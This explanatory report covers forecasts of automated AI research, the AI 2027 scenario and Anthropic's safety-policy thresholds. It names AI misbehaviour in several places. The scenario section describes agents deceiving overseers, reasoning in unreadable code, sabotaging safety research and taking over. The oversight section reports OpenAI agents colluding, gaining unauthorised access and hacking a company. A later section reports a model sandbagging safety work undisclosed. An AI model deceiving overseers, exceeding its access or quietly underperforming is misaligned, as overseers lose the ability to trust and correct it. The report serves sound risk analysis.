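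Wording made an even bigger difference to the dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that the median forecast for human-level AI in the 2023 survey was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The 2047 date was for machines that can do every task, and the 2116 date was for machines that can do every occupation, even though occupations are made up of tasks. These surveys also came before AI agents that could work for hours on their own, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

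### Twenty-five interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked fewer people but let them explain their reasons. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

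Most of the participants Field and colleagues interviewed accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible, but the researchers don't say how many expected one. All but two were comfortable discussing an explosion as if it would follow naturally from automating AI research, though they disagreed about when it would happen and how fast. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement. But in 16 interviews, participants doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, most often a shortage of computing power.

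A count would have been hard to interpret because the paper contains two definitions. One describes "exponential growth in AI capabilities", while the other, attached to the interview questions, describes explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". Someone could reasonably expect steady exponential growth without expecting the explosive growth in the second definition.

Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Their views overlapped, though. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them thought coming up with ideas would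 be harder to automate. Two said the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which fits the weak results that AI models later got on the TASTE test.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk arrive sooner.

### Secret models and red lines

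Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems for internal use. The main text gives a lower figure, ten of the 20 who answered clearly. Of the other ten, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or government action. The lower figure is safer to use because the paper explains how it divides up the answers.

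The participants who expected secrecy mainly thought companies would not want to help their competitors, or would rather use scarce chips for their own research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. Those who expected releases pointed out that companies need revenue to keep their investors. A PhD student predicted that companies would compromise by keeping their strongest model to themselves and selling cheaper ones trained from it. This has partly happened at Anthropic, whose staff use models that the public can't.

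The participants were split on red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Even supporters saw problems. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. Governments would also need to check that companies were complying, which some participants thought would require unjustifiable surveillance. A limit could also block useful work if it were set too early, and would achieve nothing if it were set too late.

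A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five clearly preferred transparency to red lines. Reports would help outsiders notice if progress accelerated, but somebody would still have to decide when to act.

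### Putting a number on acceleration

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked participants to estimate the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean progress at three times the old rate. Eight of the participants, whom METR calls experts, had experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress. The other ten were "superforecasters" with excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

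The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap almost closed because the superforecasters raised their estimates. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat humans at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many already expected that by 2027.

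The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year. For every event, the median expert gave a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally assumed that AI progressing this fast would have reached human-level general intelligence and would transform the economy. Many superforecasters doubted that, or thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such extreme changes.

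The forecast is still open. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027, so progress would have to average three times its 2018 to 2024 rate from then until the end of 2028. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled doesn't settle the forecast, because it covers one company, uses a different measure, and compares recent progress with 2024 and 2025.

### Why experts disagree about the same evidence

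More data may not resolve the disagreement about how fast and how far AI will progress. In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop for people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society that lasted a day and a half. Most participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of humans in some important areas.

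Toner and colleagues found that the two groups easily talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Each could also explain evidence against its view as temporary. When AI takes over more research tasks, for example, one group expects it to take over the rest faster, while the other expects it to reach the hard ones sooner.

The same problem affects METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. There may be no bottleneck, or there may be one that hasn't started to matter yet, so a sceptic can accept the finding and still expect progress to slow in 2028. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, and comparing how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI and by people.

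### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters underestimated the acceleration in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's November estimates imply a speed-up of about 2 times overall and about 1.7 times from AI alone.

METR's central estimate suggests that Greenblatt's forecast was too low, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the forecast could still be right. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that extra speed, as METR guesses, progress without AI would be 1.06 times as fast as before, and AI would multiply that by about 1.23, which is within Greenblatt's range.

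The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, was also surprised. Its members had published new forecasts in August 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

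Forecasts for 2025 had erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated scores on a coding test. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario may have underestimated how much AI speeds up research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's November estimate of that speedup is five months ahead of the scenario.

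Predictions based on METR's time horizon came closer but still underestimated progress. One frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that the horizon was doubling about every four months and might need five more doublings to reach 40 hours. At that pace, it would get there in spring 2027, but GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that level by November 2026. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by February considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, describes a similar change of mind, partly due to a new expectation of much larger training runs in 2026.

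### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved substantially in both directions. After publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, it pushed back its median date for full coding automation by three to five years, more because of improvements to its model than new evidence. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At that milestone, a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

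In November, all the forecasters in the group concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

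Lifland and colleagues reached the new date in several ways. They extended recent trends in AI's research taste, in the share of work that Anthropic's AI does, and in the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. They also looked at only those runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate. Most of the results fall in 2027, although the trend in reported uplift points to mid-2028. The methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the company's recent progress was a spurt, or its staff overestimate their uplift, several of the methods will be wrong together.

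A forecast date that moves by years when the forecasters improve their model, and again after one report, is too unstable for detailed planning, even though it is reasonable to change a forecast in response to new evidence.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals.

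The first date has passed, but "intern" is too vague for anyone to tell whether OpenAI reached its target. GPT-6 Astra can finish some well-specified tasks that take a skilled person a working week, which is more than many interns could manage. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed at open-ended research in the NeurIPS experiment, and even GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after the deadline, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

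It is therefore reasonable to describe what OpenAI has built as an intern who needs instructions and regular supervision, but not as one who can turn a vague question into a useful result. The 2028 target will be just as hard to judge unless OpenAI says in advance what the automated researcher must be able to do. A company's target is also weaker evidence than an independent forecast, because companies can use targets to motivate staff and attract investors.

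### How much the opinions are worth

Only 14% of the people Field and colleagues invited took part, and those who find the subject important were probably more likely to accept. Searching for papers about an "intelligence explosion" also favors people who think the idea is worth writing about, although Field and colleagues deliberately included critics. The contrast between companies and universities is based on seven current company researchers and nine academics. A single author developed the categories for the interviews, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts, so the exact counts are less reliable than the arguments.

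The interviewees suggested why the groups differ. People who strongly believe in rapid progress may leave universities to join AI companies, and those companies have to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff have an advantage because they see new models before anyone else. One participant from a frontier company had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false.

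Only five of the eight people counted as experts in METR's pilot had machine-learning research experience or an advanced degree in a relevant field. Some participants' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two people could have changed the medians considerably. Neither group dismissed a threefold acceleration, but the 20% and 8% figures are poor estimates of its probability.

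Forecasts of test scores are easier to check, and Epoch AI notes that they made up about half of an AI Digest forecasting survey. But a correct forecast of a score may be weak evidence of how well AI can do research. METR (2025) found that an AI agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

People's opinions are most useful when they are about their own work, such as which experiments AI now runs and where it still needs help. Even then, people can misjudge how fast they work, as the developers in METR's first trial did, so a good measurement should count for more than a survey. For predictions, a forecaster's track record is a better guide than their job title, but nobody has a track record of predicting what happens once AI systems do all the research.

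## How runaway progress could lead to catastrophe

Nobody has experience of fully automated AI research, so the case for expecting harm from it rests on causal arguments, each with steps that could fail. Faster progress isn't harmful in itself, and it could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner. Chan et al. and Ord worry about four possible developments along the way: society and safety research could fall behind, people could lose the ability to oversee AI development, a system with the wrong goals could shape its successors, and a small lead could turn into decisive power.

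### Society falls behind

Laws, public debate and much safety research take calendar time. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a law that took two years to pass would come after twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace. Ord adds that with bigger jumps between models, people would lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

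Runaway progress is dangerous only if AI speeds up threats more than it speeds up protection against them. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly software, so they might keep pace, although organisations still take time to install fixes. Biology is less balanced. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

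Governments could narrow that gap by preparing medical defences in advance. They could also slow the acceleration. Ord mentions limits on monthly increases in capability and compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability. Society might also get more time because AI systems could become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before they are superhuman at everything else. Toner and colleagues add that any need for new data and experiments in each field would delay the effects on the outside world. But people can use that delay only if they know the acceleration has begun, and a company could keep it secret until the resulting systems started to act outside the company.

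### People lose sight of the research

Researchers already struggle to understand everything today's AI systems produce. As AI takes over more of the research, there will be more output to check, less of it in a form people can read, and less time to check it. People who no longer do the research may also lose the expertise to judge it. Competition makes this worse, because a company that stops to check its results may fall behind one that doesn't.

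Oversight fails if people can no longer check AI systems' output and no trustworthy AI system can check it for them. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent models have become harder to oversee. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests instead worked together, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but not that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

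Developers could keep people in charge of important decisions, run their most capable systems on isolated networks and give outside auditors access. These precautions slow development proportionally more as each generation of AI gets shorter. A one-week review takes up 2% of a generation that lasts a year, but almost a quarter of one that lasts a month.

### A misaligned system shapes its successors

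A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. These goals could arise by accident during training, or somebody could plant them. If the system writes the code, training data and tests for the next model, it could pass its goals on. Ord warns that a single such system might corrupt every later one.

This requires a system with goals that last from one task to the next, a way to build them into its successor, and enough skill to hide what it is doing from people and other AI systems. A model that sometimes cheats falls far short of that. Building in the goals may be the hardest part. Human researchers don't know how to give a model exactly the goals they want, and a misaligned system would start with the same problem. Until it solved that problem, it would have a reason to hold back research that might produce a successor with different goals, which would slow the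 intelligence explosion.

Developers can interrupt the process by having an older, better-understood system build or check the next one, but this works only while the older system can understand the newer one's work.

### A small lead becomes decisive

Checks on power work as long as nobody can vastly out-think and out-act everyone else. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading company progressed ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace.

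A state might turn a lead like that into military superiority, for example in cyberspace. A company or small group with secret access to the best systems could use them to win over key officials. In the longer run, AI could make it easier to seize power within a country. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and civil servants, and automation would reduce the number needed.

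The lead is decisive only if its owner can convert it into usable power before others catch up. Leaked methods, stolen models or widely available open models could prevent that, as could technologies that favour the defender. Factories and weapons also take time to build. Even a lead that isn't decisive could cause a war, because rivals who believe it will soon become decisive have a reason to attack first.

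### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known account of how these dangers might combine, a month-by-month story called *AI 2027*. They meant it as a prediction and based it on trends, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each helping to create the next. Chinese government spies steal one of them, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent uses it to stay only a few months behind.

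AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the scenario | System | Multiplier | Stage of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | AI handles well-specified coding tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | AI nearly matches the best research engineers |
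| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | AI is better than any human programmer |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most human researchers have nothing useful to add |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | AI is better than any human at AI research |

Superintelligence follows in December 2027. The multiplier measures only how much faster algorithms improve, and *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up total progress only about fivefold. *AI 2027* also assumes severe bottlenecks. In March, Agent-3 supplies as much labour as 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast.

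OpenBrain's staff gradually lose oversight of their AI systems. They need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so they rely on Agent-2 to help. Agent-3 learns to produce results that look good to the staff rather than to be honest. Agent-4 reasons in an internal code that neither people nor Agent-3 can read. Its training has rewarded success at hard tasks much more than honesty, and its goals include continuing to do research and gaining influence. By the time Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of the company's computer security.

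A whistleblower leaks the warnings in October 2027, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide what to do. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain reached a multiplier of 25 in August, and at that rate two months of work produces about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. The United States and China let their AI systems run a huge build-up of robots and weapons. The two countries' systems, both misaligned, secretly agree on a joint successor, and the public welcomes it as part of a peace deal. In mid-2030, the successor kills almost everyone because humans are in the way of its expansion.

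In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory. The copies can no longer coordinate their lies, so the researchers catch them and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement reasons in English that people can read, but its multiplier is 20 instead of 70. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president has its American rivals sell it most of their computing power.

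Humanity survives, but the slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months compared with the other ending, to April 2028. A committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials controls it. Neither ending is meant as a recommendation. Rodriguez and Cox summarise a later scenario from the same team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, delaying superintelligence until 2040.

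### Criticisms, revisions and the record so far

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, though many readers took it as a firm prediction. Their median dates were somewhat later, and they thought the advances they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast behind the scenario's dates, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

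That forecast relied heavily on METR's time horizon and assumed that its growth would continue to speed up. Nobody knows how long the horizon must be before AI can replace every programmer at a company, and the forecasters admitted they were highly uncertain about this. They also replaced a graph after finding that they had drawn it incorrectly. A later version of their model added the time it takes to train each new system, which made the fastest accelerations less likely, as Ord's argument about generation time suggests. Limited computing power remains a problem for the forecast's later stages. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate is right and extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, a multiplier of 50 is unattainable.

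The predictions about misalignment have even less support. The authors say there is no consensus on what goals such systems would develop. Their scenario also depends heavily on the guess that AI systems will stop reasoning in words in 2027. If the systems that automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, the authors expect misalignment to be much easier to notice and the scenario to be more hopeful.

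A more general reason for caution is that a detailed story is always less likely than any one of its steps. Eight independent steps that are each 80% likely have only a 17% chance of all happening. This is a reason to doubt the details more than the danger, since other sequences of events could end just as badly.

The forecasts behind the scenario have since moved away from its dates and back again. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the January 2026 forecast put superintelligence in 2034. By November, the forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher was back in 2027.

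In April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside comparison, counted 27 of the 53 predictions in *AI 2027* as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, and the rest were still emerging or too early to test. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that the automation of coding would be the main development in early 2026. It also predicted that China would be merging its AI companies' research into one national effort by the middle of the year, but there is no public sign of that.

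If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is correct, AI is speeding up research at least as much as the scenario projected for this point. The estimate implies that AI makes the company's total progress about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of progress, as in the scenario, they must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier in the scenario rises from 2 with the last version of Agent-1 to 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027. This comparison gives Anthropic a smaller lead over the scenario than the five months Lifland and colleagues calculated, so the size of the lead depends on how one converts between the two measures.

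However, nearly all the predictions that can be checked so far concern what AI can do and how fast it improves. Agent-4's deception, the governments' reactions and the takeover are all set in 2027 or later, and accurate predictions about coding are little evidence for any of them.

### AI as a normal technology

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that predicts a very different future. They use "normal" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to advise people on how to treat it. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They still consider AI important, and count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

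They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from adopting those products. A language model is a method, and a code editor built around it is a product. Individuals may start using the editor within weeks, but a large organisation has to change how it works before it benefits much. Similarly, electric motors raised factory productivity only decades after they became available, once owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines.

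Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In such fields, they argue, use lags decades behind what the methods can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast things change. They also think test scores measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to usefulness. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work support this view of test scores.

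If they are right, several routes to catastrophe are blocked. Society would have decades to adapt. A company with a far better model could not quickly turn it into economic or military power, because it would still need customers, factories and permission. Chan and colleagues partly agree, writing that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

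The two scenarios differ most directly about 2028. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, new factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of that year. Governments waive the usual rules, and generals accept weapons with no human in the loop, because each side fears the other. Earlier technologies give no reason to expect institutions to move so fast, although countries have sometimes converted their industries quickly in wartime.

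But physical obstacles might not stop AI from becoming superintelligent. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the scenario's intelligence explosion happens inside a data centre while the rest of the world stays the same. Slow factory construction and regulation matter only later, when the systems trying to overcome them are already superintelligent. Slow adoption is also unlikely to delay automated AI research much, because AI companies start using their own models almost immediately.

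Harmful uses of AI don't always depend on adoption. An AI agent can break into a hospital's computers even if the hospital has never adopted AI, but the hospital has to adopt better defences to stop it. Slow adoption could therefore make some dangers worse. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, also calls for defences to keep up with attackers. It accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where power depends on physical production and many people's cooperation, as it does for most companies and armies.

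### Whether safety research could keep pace

AI systems that speed up AI development could also speed up the work of making AI safe. Anthropic's agents have already beaten experienced researchers at fixing well-understood alignment failures. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on each generation of trusted AI systems checking the next, more capable one.

For safety research to keep pace with capability research, AI would have to speed up both by about the same factor. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast, six months will produce five years' worth of capability research but only two and a half years' worth of safety research. Even if both sped up equally, governments and the public would have only six months to react.

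Safety research may gain less from AI agents than other AI research does. Agents do best when they have a score to improve, and no score exists for a danger that nobody has noticed. People also need to trust the work, including when its results might lead them to restrict the system that did it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A company that missed such behaviour would overestimate how much safety research it was getting.

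A developer has some control over how fast safety research goes, because it can give that work more of its chips and AI workers, or pause work on capabilities while safety catches up. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is reluctant to do either because its rival is two months behind. A rule binding both companies would remove much of that pressure if compliance could be reliably checked.

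## Anthropic: public statements compared with its safety policy

Anthropic has called for rules that bind every frontier developer. In the meantime, its safety framework separates what the company will do alone from what it would do only if competitors did the same. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. It is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks.

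One of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy is for AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, because its models are probably strongest there and because faster AI progress could make every other danger in the policy arrive sooner.

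### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
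- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress at the old pace in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old pace.

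Anthropic stresses that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. If Cotra's estimate is right, Anthropic's staff could become several times more productive without the company reaching the threshold.

The July revision also specified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown, because the existing trend might continue. For example, if ideas became so much harder to find that progress would have halved without AI, and AI kept it at the old rate, AI would have doubled the pace without meeting the threshold. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

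That is a sensible way to detect an explosion but a poor guide to whether people can still oversee the research. Oversight depends on how much of the work AI does, whether or not the overall pace rises. A separate threshold partly fills this gap by covering AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage the training of their successors.

### What meeting the threshold requires

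For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own plans next to its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. For automated research, the plans and recommendations are as follows.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen models | Complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security | Make a strong case that theft would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state were behind it |
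| Jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) | Have in-house testers who find more of them than outside bug hunters do | Make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not rely on them |
| Insiders | Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems | Make a strong case that malicious employees, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |
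| Models with dangerous goals | Test Claude's behavior systematically, including by studying its internal workings | Make a strong case that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, allowing for evidence that AI systems may have manipulated |

Anthropic's recommendations set out results to achieve, but its own plan lists tasks, and it could complete them all and still be unable to show that its models were safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the commitment at this threshold as one to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets and "not hard commitments". Some of the work also began long before Anthropic was close to the threshold. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had launched the planned security projects.

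Two firmer obligations depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as having crossed the automated research threshold. The first is outside review. If a risk report covers such a model and redactions prevent readers of the public version from properly judging its conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must see the full text. Anthropic may withhold from the reviewer only what the law or its legal rights require. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified.

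The second obligation is to delay development, but only in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level of capability has contained the risk. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

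In a close race, neither promise is likely to apply. Anthropic can't be clearly ahead if a rival is about to reach the same level, and a single careless rival releases it from matching the others. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's capability index together, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that it leads alone. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to.

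### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, was stricter. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from June 2026, summarises the policy's central commitment as a promise to pause development if the company's models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. The post calls this the only commitment that really bound the company.

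The next major version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two. The lower level covered AI that could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one covered AI that could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place, regardless of what competitors did.

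Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system on February 24. The company explained that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

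The rewrite therefore replaced a rule about Anthropic's own models with one that depends on other developers' models. The threshold for automated research is also higher than the lower threshold from 2025. The policy no longer has a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, although Anthropic says it might make sense to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements.

In return, Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, disclose when it considers a risk significant, and say where it has made redactions. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has been able to demand an outside review. But Anthropic changed its definition of the automated research threshold in April and again in July, so anyone checking whether the company has crossed it must first find out which definition applied.

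### From "less than 2" to "met"

The first risk report under the new system, in February 2026, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this to be weak evidence. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It also found that the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

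By the second report, on August 14, that possibility had become the main issue. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, but thought AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster trends going until July.

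Anthropic next addressed the subject in the prospectus for its share sale, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the version filed on October 26, it warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this passage with two later versions. In the first amendment, on November 2, Anthropic admitted that it had already failed to recognise such an acceleration until afterwards, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

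METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) three days later. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It had calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

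Although 1.97 is less than 2, nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell them apart. In Anthropic's own example, effective compute would grow 76-fold a year at 1.97 and 81-fold at 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The private report gave some support to the lower figure, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public version left out how close the company thought it was to a threshold that has consequences.

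METR's separate estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled by October doesn't settle the matter either. The policy compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and METR's estimates imply a ratio of only about 1.7.

On November 9, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing the model's tests and risks. Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff and that Anthropic did not consider the threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had tested the model in September and contributed a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

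The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the system card, which covers a single model. Anthropic also removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

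The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations, with good reason. Test scores show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that caused it. If Anthropic waited for a clear trend, it would take precautions one or more generations late, and it had just admitted to missing one acceleration.

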